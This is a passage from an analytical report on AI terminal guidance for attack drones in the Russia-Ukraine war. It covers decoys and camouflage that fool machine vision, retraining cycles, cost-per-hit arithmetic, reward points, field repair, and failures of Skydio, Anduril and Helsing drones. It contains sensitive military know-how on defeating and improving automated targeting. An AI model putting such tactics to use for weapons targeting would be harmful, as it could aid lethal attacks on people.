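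Dummies are far more common. In November 2026 УНН reported that Russian troops had built false firing positions with mannequins in occupied territory to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes the aim as making the other side waste ammunition. Later that month Geekweek Interia's *Rosja kupuje w Chinach dmuchane czołgi i samoloty* reported that Russia was buying inflatable tanks and aircraft in China. None of these reports gives the number of drones that attacked a dummy or specifies whether a person or a computer chose the target.

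In August 2026, however, the Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed a Telegram channel's assessment that Russian drones with AI could find vehicles even under trees. The channel has an obvious interest in making Russian weapons look good. Its claim also goes well beyond the Lancet videos of 2024, none of which showed an attack on a camouflaged target.

### Whether people are harder to fool

Deception also works on people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) recounts making a fake radio call for help in January 2025, while serving in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine. He pretended to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker there to check the position. The Russians had been listening, and the Ukrainians learned from their reaction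 who held the trench.

Maurin, who has since founded a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should aim deception at automated systems too. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

Russian troops also use decoys to mislead human drone crews. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published in December 2026, describes dummy weapons left in plain view near real equipment that is much better hidden. A crew that has found one launcher may stop looking for another. The same trick should work on an autonomous drone that attacks the first object it identifies with enough confidence.

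A crew can catch a decoy launcher by looking for wheel tracks, checking whether the launcher has moved since yesterday and watching for soldiers bringing ammunition. The navigator can ask the reconnaissance crew for another angle, and the pilot can call off the attack if doubts remain. Most of this help comes from outside the attack drone. An FPV pilot with a few seconds of video and no second drone overhead has much less evidence, and may spot decoys no better than software does.

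Direct comparisons of people and models are rare. Stein and colleagues, Woo and Lee, and Shrestha and colleagues did not show their pictures to pilots. Research on everyday objects offers a rough guide. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested people and dozens of models on sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. The best models, trained on enormous collections of pictures, matched or beat people on most of the tests. But people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and nobody was trying to deceive them. A small model on a single-use drone would probably do worse than the best ones in that study.

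Geirhos and colleagues also found that people and models tended to fail on different pictures, which is a reason to use both. For example, zebra stripes that might hide a truck from a recogniser make it conspicuous to anyone watching the video.

How much a human operator helps depends on how operator and software divide the work. The Hornet's operator can confirm or change a target that the software suggests, and so may be able to reject a mannequin or add a striped truck that the software missed. An operator who can only approve or reject suggestions can stop an attack on the mannequin but can't add the truck. An operator supervising several drones at once, which the Hornet allows, has less time to look for targets that the software hasn't marked.

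A weapon that chooses its own targets has no operator to check its choice. LB.ua reports that a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target with AI. It isn't clear whether the software mistook the station for something military or its developers had trained it to find fuel supplies. Either way, no operator was there to see the civilians at the pumps and call off the attack.

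### How quickly a model can catch up

Developers can partly counter the enemy's new disguises by training a model on them, and Ukraine has plenty of combat footage to use. Its opponents are also collecting battlefield data, and Kostiuk and colleagues warn that NATO could lose its technological lead as this data is systematically gathered for Russian and Chinese models.

The first step is to collect pictures of the disguise, but the most useful ones are often missing. If a recogniser overlooks a striped truck, it doesn't record that a truck was there. If jamming has cut the link, the drone's last pictures are destroyed with it, so developers learn least from attacks under jamming, when automatic guidance matters most. Reconnaissance drones can supply some of the missing pictures, but they film from higher up and from different angles. A minute of video contains about 1,500 pictures, but nearly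 all show the same truck from almost the same side.

People then have to label the pictures. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 pictures take about 42 hours, or roughly a working day for five people. Pictures that may show dummies take longer, because someone has to find out which launchers were real, sometimes by waiting to see whether one burns like a vehicle with fuel in it. A wrong label trains the model to attack the dummy or ignore the real launcher.

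Training is often the shortest step. A single powerful computer may be able to adjust a small existing model to a few thousand new pictures in hours. Developers must then check that the new version still finds plain trucks and hasn't begun to flag other things. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

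Finally, the new model has to reach the drones, which could easily take longer than the training. A module in a crate near the front keeps its old software until somebody connects it to a computer, and a brigade may have drones from several makers.

Neither army has published how long the whole cycle takes. A simple calculation shows why it matters. If developers need r days to put a new model on the drones, and the enemy changes its disguise every T days, then:

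share of time the model is out of date = r / T

If updating the model takes 14 days and the enemy changes its disguise every 60 days, the model is out of date about 23% of the time. If the enemy changes its disguise every 14 days or sooner, the model never catches up.

The enemy also needs time to adapt. Soldiers can paint one truck in an afternoon, but repainting thousands takes far longer, and trucks in the old paint remain recognisable in the meantime. Early changes can still come quickly. The first reports of stripes date from late May 2026, and by 4 June there were photographs of trucks with swirls. Humphreys said in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the same Texas laboratory, that a model would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle paint, "after which the paint scheme could be changed". A spokesperson for Brave1 said Ukrainian developers were adapting to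 the new camouflage, but gave no timetable.

Developers don't always need thousands of photographs. Stein and colleagues used 1,080 artificial pictures, and even drawing crude black bars across the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6. The bars don't look like real camouflage, so the model probably improved because it learned to recognize partly hidden vehicles. A model trained on many disguises may rely less on paint and more on shape, which would make each new camouflage scheme less useful to the enemy.

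Adding a second kind of sensor to a drone also makes deception more expensive. To fool a drone that compares daylight and thermal images, a dummy has to be warm in the right places, and a real truck needs a covering that hides its engine's heat as well as its outline. Armies have such coverings and heated dummies, but they cost more than paint or an unheated balloon. The thermal camera also raises the price of every drone that carries one.

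Human pilots can adapt to a new paint scheme much faster than autonomous drones can. A pilot who gets one photograph and a message from a neighbouring unit can recognise striped trucks on the next flight. A good dummy is harder to deal with this way, because a photograph of it would look the same as one of the real launcher.

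## What each hit costs with and without automatic guidance

Guidance software that an enemy can sometimes fool may still be worth buying if it makes the average attack cheaper. Ukraine can afford only about a third of what its arms industry could produce, so price matters. But a cheap drone that usually misses can cost more in the end than a dearer one that usually hits. The useful measure is:

cost per hit = cost of one launch / hit rate

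Jajcay estimated that the materials for one FPV sortie cost about $500. About 43% of his team's launches hit their target, so each hit took 2.3 drones on average and cost about $1,160.

### When a guidance module pays for itself

A guidance module makes hits cheaper if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the cost of a launch:

new hit rate / old hit rate > new cost / old cost

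If the module raises the cost of a launch by 10%, to $550, Jajcay's team would break even at a hit rate of 47%, or about four more hits in every 100 launches than before. At 86%, twice the old rate, a hit would cost about $640. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

| Hit rate without the module | Cost per hit at $500 a launch | Break-even hit rate at $550 a launch | Cost per hit at $550 if the rate doubles |
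|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,000 | 11% | $2,750 |
| 20% | $2,500 | 22% | $1,375 |
| 43% | $1,163 | 47% | $640 |
| 80% | $625 | 88% | impossible |

At these prices, a buyer short of money is choosing between eleven basic drones and ten guided ones.

The 10% figure comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, which makes the TFL-1. *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) reports his claim that the module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective for 10% more money. The Vyriy-10 drone with a TFL-1 cost 18,500 hryvnias, or $448 according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. Hubina's article converts the same sum to $382, but the exchange rate it uses elsewhere gives $448.

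DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) put the module's price at about $70. Subtracting that from $448 leaves $378 for the plain drone, so the module raises the price by about 19%, within the 10 to 20% range the company has given at other times. The true increase may be smaller, because the module replaces the drone's usual camera. Even with a 20% increase, Jajcay's team would break even at a hit rate of about 52%.

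### Where a fourfold gain could come from

A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so guidance can quadruple it only if it starts at 25% or less. A hit rate of 43% can rise by a factor of 2.3 at most.

Better guidance alone couldn't have doubled the hit rate of Jajcay's team. Of its drones, 43% reached the target and exploded, while about 10% reached it but didn't explode. If a perfect module had brought every drone to its target and the charges had failed at the same rate, 81% of launches would have counted as hits. Each hit would then have cost about $680, still a saving of more than 40%.

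Many crews started from a lower rate. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones had only a 10 to 15% chance of success, and that highly skilled operators typically reached 30 to 50%. Robert Brovdi, who led the Madyar's Birds drone regiment, put the rate at 20 to 40% for units on both sides at the end of 2024, counting only recorded strikes that reached the target. Artem Veselov, a maker of long-range strike drones, quotes him in Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026). A fourfold gain is therefore arithmetically possible for a weak or badly jammed unit, but not for a good one, because four times 30% is already more than 100%.

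Azhnyuk's own example starts from such a low rate. He told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed a rise from 20% to 80%. CSIS reports a similar rise, from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and says interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. It concludes that strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges imply three and a half to eight times. Agreement among people who build, buy and use the modules is also weaker evidence than a log of launches.

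The hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose that of 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on and 48 of those hit. The hit rate is 80% per lock but 48% per launch, and only the rate per launch belongs in the cost formula. The maker's term "effectiveness" could mean either rate, or the number of targets destroyed. The choice of targets can change the result just as much. A manual drone loses its link behind a hill, so the hit rate there without automatic guidance may be close to zero, and almost any success would be a huge improvement.

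Results from two units give some idea of the range of costs with guidance. One unit hit with all of its first ten TFL-1 drones, so at $550 a launch it paid $550 per hit. Some of its targets lay where hills or buildings block the radio link, and it ordered 30 more modules, according to Velhan. The Nemesis brigade bought 100 modules, and half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. If those strikes were launches, it paid about $1,100 per hit. That is only 5% less than Jajcay's team paid without guidance, but it would save two-thirds for a crew that had been hitting 15% of the time, at $3,333 per hit.

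The module may not save money for the best pilots. The commander of the Typhoon drone unit, who goes by "Michael", tested machine vision a couple of times and found the results inconclusive. Euromaidan Press reported in March 2025 that he thought a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach the 80% hit rate that developers advertised. If so, a $50 module that left the hit rate unchanged would raise that pilot's cost per hit from $625 to about $690.

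### Why price doesn't explain manual control of cheap drones

On most of these figures, the module easily pays for itself. DroneXL calculated from the maker's numbers that it cuts the cost of a successful strike by roughly 40 to 70%. Even if guidance raised a crew's hit rate only from 20% to 25%, each hit would cost $2,200 instead of $2,500. Price alone therefore can't explain why an army would keep flying cheap drones by hand.

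Armies have been buying more automatic guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones began to get automatic targeting on a large scale in 2025, after Jajcay had left the front. His 43% is therefore a baseline from an earlier stage of the war. DroneXL, citing another outlet, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian factories were fitting tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules.

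Ukraine planned to make 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026, or about 580,000 a month, so tens of thousands of modules a month would equip only about 3 to 15% of them. Other companies' modules would add to that share. In September 2025, Azhnyuk expected most drones at the front to have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026.

Part of the delay may come from obstacles other than price. The maker of the ZIR module told CSIS that fitting it to a new type of drone could take from several weeks to a month. A large manufacturer can spread that work over 100,000 drones, but a workshop that changes its design every few months has to repeat it each time. Chips can also be hard to get at any price, since China has banned sales of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine.

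### What expensive guidance has to achieve

The cost comparison changes when guidance costs more than the aircraft. The HF-1 is a plywood attack drone with software from the German company Helsing. In Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, a Ukrainian officer, Oleksandr Karpiuk, complains that the HF-1 cost €16,700 when a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Helsing disputes the figure. A partner company had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800.

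| Drone | Date of price | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 | September 2025 | $448 |
| Vyriy 15 with terminal guidance | July 2026 | about $500 |
| HF-1 without Helsing's software | 2025 | up to €1,800 |
| Drone similar to the HF-1 | 2025 | up to €2,200 |
| HF-1 with Helsing's software | 2025 | €16,700 (Helsing disputes this) |

At Karpiuk's prices, the HF-1 costs 7.6 times as much as its rival. If the rival hits more than 13% of the time, the HF-1 costs more per hit even if it never misses. A unit could send seven of the cheaper drones for the price of one HF-1. If each had an independent 20% chance of hitting, at least one would hit 79% of the time, although a crew would have to launch and fly all seven.

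Helsing replied that front-line drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost. That figure is the best case, so it gives little idea of the average. The founder of a Kyiv drone laboratory said the software had problems but was working really well and could hit targets up to 75 kilometres away. By July 2026, however, the Vyriy 15, a drone in the $500 class with terminal guidance, had reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 kilometres away (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*).

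Price probably counted against the HF-1, but it wasn't the only problem. Kyiv Post reports that Helsing had delivered about half of the 4,000 drones in a 2024 deal, and that some 40% of those delivered were still in Ukraine's stores, according to a German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025. A delivered drone costs a unit nothing more to buy, so if units left the HF-1 in storage, they may have lacked crews for it or doubted that it worked.

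The same applies to Helsing's newer model, the HX-2. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the drone had trouble taking off in front-line trials and lacked some of its AI components. Helsing replied, in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, that orders were growing and that the HX-2 had hit close to 100% of its targets in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Those tests did not expose the drone to Russian fire.

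### Crews, darkness and valuable targets

Veselov adds the cost of the crew, transport and launch to the price of the drone before dividing by the chance of success. This makes guidance more attractive. If these added costs came to $500 a launch, a $50 module would raise the total by 5% instead of 10%, and Jajcay's team would break even at a 45% success rate.

Pilots' time may be scarcer than money. In good conditions a sortie took Jajcay's team about 15 minutes, so at a 43% hit rate each hit took about 35 minutes of flying and waiting. An 81% hit rate would reduce that to about 19 minutes. Fewer launches also give the enemy fewer chances to find the crew. According to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose through the spring and summer of 2025 because Russian forces concentrated on locating their hiding places.

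CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in less than a day, while Jajcay describes a basic pilot's course of about five weeks. The shorter training doesn't replace the course, because a pilot with terminal guidance still has to fly the drone to the target area.

For night flights, the camera accounts for most of the added price. Jajcay found that drones with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model and were in short supply, though in winter Ukraine is dark for 14 hours a day. For interceptor drones, Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists a detection module from The Fourth Law at about $300, or about $800 with a thermal camera. The camera therefore costs about $500, more than a Vyriy-10 with guidance. In daylight, a drone that costs twice as much as the basic model has to hit twice as often to match its cost per hit, but this comparison hardly matters at night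 because the basic model isn't flown then.

The formula also assigns every hit the same value. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports a strike that would have been worth launching even with a one-in-40,000 chance of success. A helicopter may be gone before a second drone arrives, so the crew should send whichever drone is most likely to hit, even if it costs $50 or several thousand dollars more.

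A tank can absorb many hits. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst whom Veselov cites, estimated in 2026 that it often takes 15 or more FPV drones to stop a well-protected armoured vehicle and 30 or more to stop a tank. Thirty drones cost about $15,000, which is still a low price for stopping a tank. A guidance module that doubles the number of hits may not halve the number of drones needed, because the pilot may be better than the software at finding thin armour.

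Ukraine's military has begun to calculate the cost of each strike with a system called Mission Control. Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1636* reported in August 2026 that, by the system's figures, killing a soldier cost Ukraine $3,032 and each dollar spent on strikes caused nearly $5 of Russian losses. Separate Mission Control figures for guided and manual drones would be far better evidence than anything a manufacturer has published.

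### When a mortar is cheaper

Both kinds of drone also compete with older weapons. Jajcay says a mortar shell costs less than $100, as does a munition dropped from a reusable drone. At $100 a shell, a mortar matches the $1,160 per hit of his team's drones if about one shell in twelve hits. Perfect guidance would cut the drone's cost to $680 per hit, and about one shell in seven would then have to hit to match it.

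In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Jajcay again compares drones with mortars. A night-vision drone can cost $1,000, the price of ten shells, so a mortar crew can miss nine times and hit with the tenth shell for the cost of one drone sortie. The crew can usually hit the target in under five minutes, and neither jamming nor fog stops the shells. The comparison leaves out the price of the mortar and the work of carrying heavy ammunition to it.

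Fewer than one in ten of Jajcay's team's sorties succeeded at something that only an FPV drone could do, so each of those strikes cost more than $5,000 in drones. Better guidance wouldn't have saved much of that money, since the waste came from choosing a drone in the first place. Jajcay says mortars struggle against moving vehicles and soldiers inside bunkers. Terminal guidance has more to offer against the vehicles, but it can do little against the soldiers if the pilot can't see far enough into the bunker to mark them.

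According to RUSI, many Ukrainian commanders still value anti-tank missiles and artillery highly because these weapons respond faster than FPV drones and destroy vehicles more reliably. Ukraine relies on FPV drones partly because it has far more of them than missiles.

### What reward points do to the choice

Ukraine also rewards units for results through a scheme called ePoints. A unit earns points for killing or disabling Russian soldiers and destroying equipment, and spends them instead of cash in an online state marketplace, where the state pays the manufacturer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim should have at least two supporting videos. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) says 95% of drone units have joined. By mid-2026, units had ordered more than 500,000 drones with points, according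 to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

According to Janes, the 2026 tariff includes 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. In September 2025 a point was worth about 10,000 hryvnias, or $242, in equipment. At that rate a unit earns about $2,900 for a casualty, two and a half times what a hit cost Jajcay's team. It earns about $9,700 for destroying a tank, less than the price of Kofman's 30 drones, so a unit that cared only about points would usually go after infantry.

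These dollar values are rough. At the old rate, the 914,101 points that units earned in May 2026 would be worth about 9 billion hryvnias, but their orders over nearly a year came to only 33 billion. Either a point now buys less or units are saving many of their points.

The government adjusts the rewards to influence what units do. In September 2025, it doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers to encourage attacks on small groups of infantry, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. A later change multiplies the points for innovative uses of uncrewed systems, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system*.

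Strikes with the TFL-1 also earn extra points, according to the company's September 2025 announcement, which didn't give the number. If a $50 module leaves the hit rate at 43%, it adds $116 to the cost of each hit, which is less than half a point is worth. A unit that got an extra half point for every guided strike would therefore gain more than it spent on modules, even though they didn't improve its hit rate.

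A rise in orders for the TFL-1 since the bonus began could mean that it hits more often, earns more points, or both. Weak demand would be more informative, because units would be turning down guidance that the state was rewarding them for using.

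## Repairing and modifying drones at the front

Drones that never take off also add to the cost of a hit. Jajcay found that about a quarter of FPV drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, and his team's 43% hit rate leaves those out. So of 100 drones delivered, about 75 could fly and about 32 would hit the target and explode, or more if somebody could repair some of the other 25.

FPV drones are often unreliable, even though they have few parts. Jajcay attributed the failures to cheap components from dubious suppliers and to poor quality control on many small assembly lines. One unit might get its drones from many organisations, each with its own way of building them. Batteries often died mid-flight. The explosive charge failed in about 10% of all sorties, or nearly one in five of those that reached the target.

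### What a workshop can fix

Crews usually discover a fault only when they prepare a drone for launch. According to Jajcay, the most common faults are in the receiver that takes the pilot's commands and the transmitter that sends the video. Both are easy to notice because the drone doesn't respond to the controller or the goggles stay dark. Crews can sometimes fix the fault on the spot by installing new software. Otherwise, they often strip the drone for spare parts.

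Stripping faulty drones for parts can recover a good share of the losses. Suppose that about half of the 25 faulty drones have only a bad receiver and the rest have only a bad video transmitter. A technician can build 12 working drones from 12 pairs of broken ones. The team then has 87 drones to fly instead of 75, and gets about 37 hits instead of 32. But the parts have to fit, which is less likely when the drones come from a dozen makers.

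Pilots do some of this work themselves. The analyst from the Typhoon unit told Gosselin-Malo that FPV pilots "need to be a bit like engineers", able to repair a drone at their position and get it flying again after a crash. Typhoon's team also includes engineers who modify drones quickly. When Russian jammers cover a drone's usual frequencies, a workshop can change the radio's settings or fit a different radio.

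Russian units have built larger workshops. *Волокно возможностей* (Astrakhan, 2026), a report for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes one near the front that has returned thousands of drones to service. Its technicians also restore captured Ukrainian drones and make their own machines for winding fibre-optic cable. In December 2026 the Russian site RuNews24 described a regimental workshop that is not on any official staffing list. It works on more than 100 drones at once, assembling them, installing new software, adding control channels, waterproofing the electronics and improving resistance to jamming. Both accounts come from Russian media with an interest in praising their army, but the tasks they list are similar to those Jajcay and Typhoon describe.

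Workshops also study the other side's equipment. Radio Svoboda's *Що бачить російський дрон* describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists work almost nonstop, examining the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones.

### What a guidance module adds

Terminal guidance adds a small computer and a camera to the drone. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that developers install these alongside the standard electronics. The flight controller, the circuit board that keeps the drone stable, still drives the motors, but during the final approach it takes steering commands from the added computer instead of the pilot.

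The module's software therefore has to suit the aircraft. A heavier battery makes a drone slower to turn, and different propellers change how strongly it responds to a command. A pilot notices within a minute and moves the stick differently. A module still set for the original parts may steer too far and correct too late, making the drone swing from side to side.

Automatic steering also depends on the camera's angle. If someone remounts the camera 2 degrees off the angle set in the software, the computer's estimate of "straight ahead" is off by about 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres. The module can correct this as the drone gets closer, but the drone flies a curve instead of a direct path, which makes a moving target harder to hit. Everyday workshop changes, such as a new battery or camera mount, can therefore upset the automatic steering even when no part is broken.

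A soldier can probably replace a module with an identical one on a supported drone, but moving it to an unfamiliar type can take engineers up to a month. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that developers tune modules to particular airframes and that soldiers cannot swap them in the field, which seems too strong for the newer products. The Nemesis brigade bought 100 TFL-1 modules separately from its drones, and CSIS found that the ZIR module came with ready-made settings for standard quadcopters with 7- to 10-inch propellers. For fixed-wing drones, ZIR's maker supplied only the essential wiring and parts and left the aircraft's manufacturer to balance the weight and place the camera.

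CSIS reports that Ukraine's armed forces approved 140 drone designs in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. No module maker could spend a month on each design, so units with unusual drones are likely to wait longest for guidance or go without it.

Software can also have faults that a soldier can't see. In a bench test, a module may switch on, show a clear picture and draw a box around a target, yet be running an old version that loses moving vehicles. Finding this out takes a test flight, and a crew short of time may learn it only when a drone misses. Developers encrypt the software so that Russia can't copy it from a captured drone. CSIS counts the encryption as an advantage for Ukraine, but it also stops a workshop from reading the code to find the fault.

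Even so, extra faults alone aren't a strong reason to reject modules. If every part has to work, then:

share of drones ready for guided flight = share without a basic fault × share with a working module

If a quarter of drones are faulty and 5% of modules are broken, 71% of drones are ready instead of 75%. To make up for that, Jajcay's team would need a hit rate of about 45% instead of 43%. If modules doubled the hit rate, they would have to fail far more often to cancel out the gain. A pilot may also still be able to fly a drone with a broken module by hand, as long as the fault hasn't cut off the video.

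### How quickly soldiers and suppliers can respond

Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons about drones, AI and electronic warfare can go out of date within weeks. CSIS says an enemy can also copy new hardware in weeks. The National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones, which Vivdych reported, took somewhat longer, and workshops had to learn to handle cable spools as well as radios.

A unit can respond fastest to a change in frequency, because its pilots can switch before the next flight if their radios already cover a channel that still works. A local manufacturer can change a part in its next batch. Repair crews, soldiers and engineers often work near each other, and Kostiuk and colleagues credit this direct contact with the quick development of Ukraine's ground robots.

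Some automatic equipment responds to interference faster than any workshop can. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, has a radio that scans for interference and switches frequencies by itself, according to CSIS.

Software updates can be quick too, if the devices are connected. The Ukrainian company Zvook runs ground stations that identify aircraft by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples for training, and then updates all the stations remotely. Guidance modules on drones in storage aren't connected in this way.

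Foreign suppliers are farther from the front and take longer to modify their drones. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while it developed a better drone in response to complaints about an earlier one. A workshop at the front would be useless if it took two years to change a radio. This comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because Skydio was developing a whole aircraft, mostly for civilian customers, but it still shows why a unit might prefer a crude drone it can alter itself.

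### Skydio and Anduril in Ukraine

Several Western drones that are more automated than ordinary FPV drones have done badly in Ukraine. In April 2024, Fornusek's article *WSJ* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that users found small American drones expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. According to Babel, Russian electronic warfare made Skydio's reconnaissance drones fly off course and get lost. Ukrainian officials also complained that American drones sometimes failed to take off, couldn't carry much or fell short of their advertised range.

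Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, accepted much of this. He said the "general reputation for every class of U.S. drone in Ukraine" was that other systems worked better. Skydio told CSIS that its X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because it followed American military requirements from the early 2010s. Those requirements reflected Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. Skydio says it had warned that the drone would struggle.

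The X2's main weakness was therefore its radio. Its automation may have added to the problem, because Skydio's camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, where the ground showed enough detail. Reconnaissance drones usually fly much higher, so the X2 couldn't rely on its cameras if jamming cut off satellite navigation. Skydio's later fixes included better automation, which raised this limit to 300 metres. Its newer X10D can also resist jamming, and the company had sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine by the time of CSIS's March 2025 report.

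In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* examined setbacks at Anduril, an American arms company. According to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, the newspaper reported that Anduril's Altius attack drones lost communication and missed their targets. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024. The lost links suggest a radio problem, but the misses could have come from the radio, the guidance or the crews.

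Anduril says it has sent hundreds of Altius drones to Ukraine. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that they had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Reuters. That could be true even if the drones failed too often for the units that flew them. DroneXL (2025), summarising Reuters' investigation, reports that two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests. It also reports that Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022, where they soon ran into problems. Anduril said it had learned from those problems, as the Ghost had since proved, but a video from January 2025 showed one spinning out of control. The crashes and the video aren't enough to blame automation, because motors and flight controls fail on manual drones too.

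At least one automated American drone succeeded. GovExec (2024) quotes Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, whose V-BAT reconnaissance drone flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in a June 2024 test with "no impact to our aircraft". Officials had assumed it would fail like all the others and insisted on a trial in battle. A Ukrainian operator later supported Tseng's account.

### Helsing's HX-2

The best-documented case is Helsing's HX-2. Its software proposes a target, the operator confirms it, and the drone then flies to it automatically. A German Defence Ministry presentation from November 2025 listed problems from front-line trials. The drones had trouble at take-off, and Kutielieva and Balachuk report that jamming near the front also cut the drones' links with their operators.

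Some drones also lacked the functions that were supposed to make them autonomous. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* lists terminal guidance, navigation on the way to the target and visual target acquisition as missing. Misses by those drones show that Helsing hadn't delivered what the crews needed, but they aren't evidence that the missing software works badly.

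Militarnyi's *WELT* relays details from a Ukrainian document cited by the German newspaper Die Welt. The HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases. The reasons for the failures included unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets and rigid touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Bloomberg separately reported that only 25% of the drones in one unit's trials launched, which its sources blamed on mechanical faults in the catapult.

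The table separates the reported problems by the part that failed.

| System | Reported problem | Most likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2 | Jamming cut the link | Radio with fixed frequencies |
| Skydio drones | Flew off course | Navigation under jamming |
| Altius | Lost communication | Radio |
| Altius | Missed targets | Unclear |
| HX-2 | Failed to launch | Mostly the catapult |
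| HX-2 | Lost links and unstable video | Radio |
| HX-2 | Arrived without some automatic functions | Production or supply |
| HX-2 | Had trouble acquiring targets | Machine vision or camera |
| HX-2 | Forced operators into risky manoeuvres | Design of the touch controls |

Only one of these problems clearly concerns a machine's ability to find or follow a target, and most would also have stopped a manual drone. But it makes little difference to a crew with a target to hit whether the software or the catapult failed, and a complex system can fail in more ways.

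In a reply to Bloomberg relayed by Kyiv Post, Helsing denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off and said it was confident that good test results would carry over to the battlefield. In a press release on 19 January, Helsing (2026) said more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone, and that the unit which had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. It added that the HX-2 was approved for front-line use and that several hundred were arriving each month.

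The HX-2 has done much better on test ranges. UNITED24 Media reported that it hit with all 17 launches in a German trial in October 2025. Chance alone can't easily explain the gap, since five hits in 14 are compatible with a true hit rate of roughly 13 to 65%, while 17 in 17 suggest a rate of at least 80%. The conditions certainly differed, and the drones may have too. In November 2026, Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that two German attack drone variants had passed further trials, without Russian jamming.

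DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew maintaining and flying an AI drone. The crew had a technician, an electrician, a pilot and a navigator, so the automation hadn't made it any smaller than many FPV teams. When they first tried to launch, the motor didn't start because of a fault in the connection between the drone and its ground station. The unit's senior sergeant said this happened from time to time. The second launch worked, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck.

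The crew had found other shortcomings, which they wouldn't make public. They had a support chat with Helsing and were waiting for its staff to visit, rather than changing the software themselves. Helsing told DW it was still adapting the drone to Russian electronic warfare. Relying on the manufacturer can work. The same unit had poor results with the older HF-1 until Helsing responded to its feedback. The HF-1 then hit more than half of its targets near Pokrovsk, the sergeant said.

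Later reports on the HX-2 are more favourable, though most come from people with a stake in the drone. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a video by Ukrainian state-owned media in which soldiers of the 59th Brigade said about 80% of their launches hit. In October 2026, a defence industry source told Rozouvan (*Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026) that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year. The source called the soldiers "our end-users", which suggests a connection to the seller. As recently as July, according to DW, Helsing had said the drone hadn't flown often enough at the front for a basic assessment. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* agreed that demand had grown but doubted that Helsing could produce enough drones.

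### What automation saves in training

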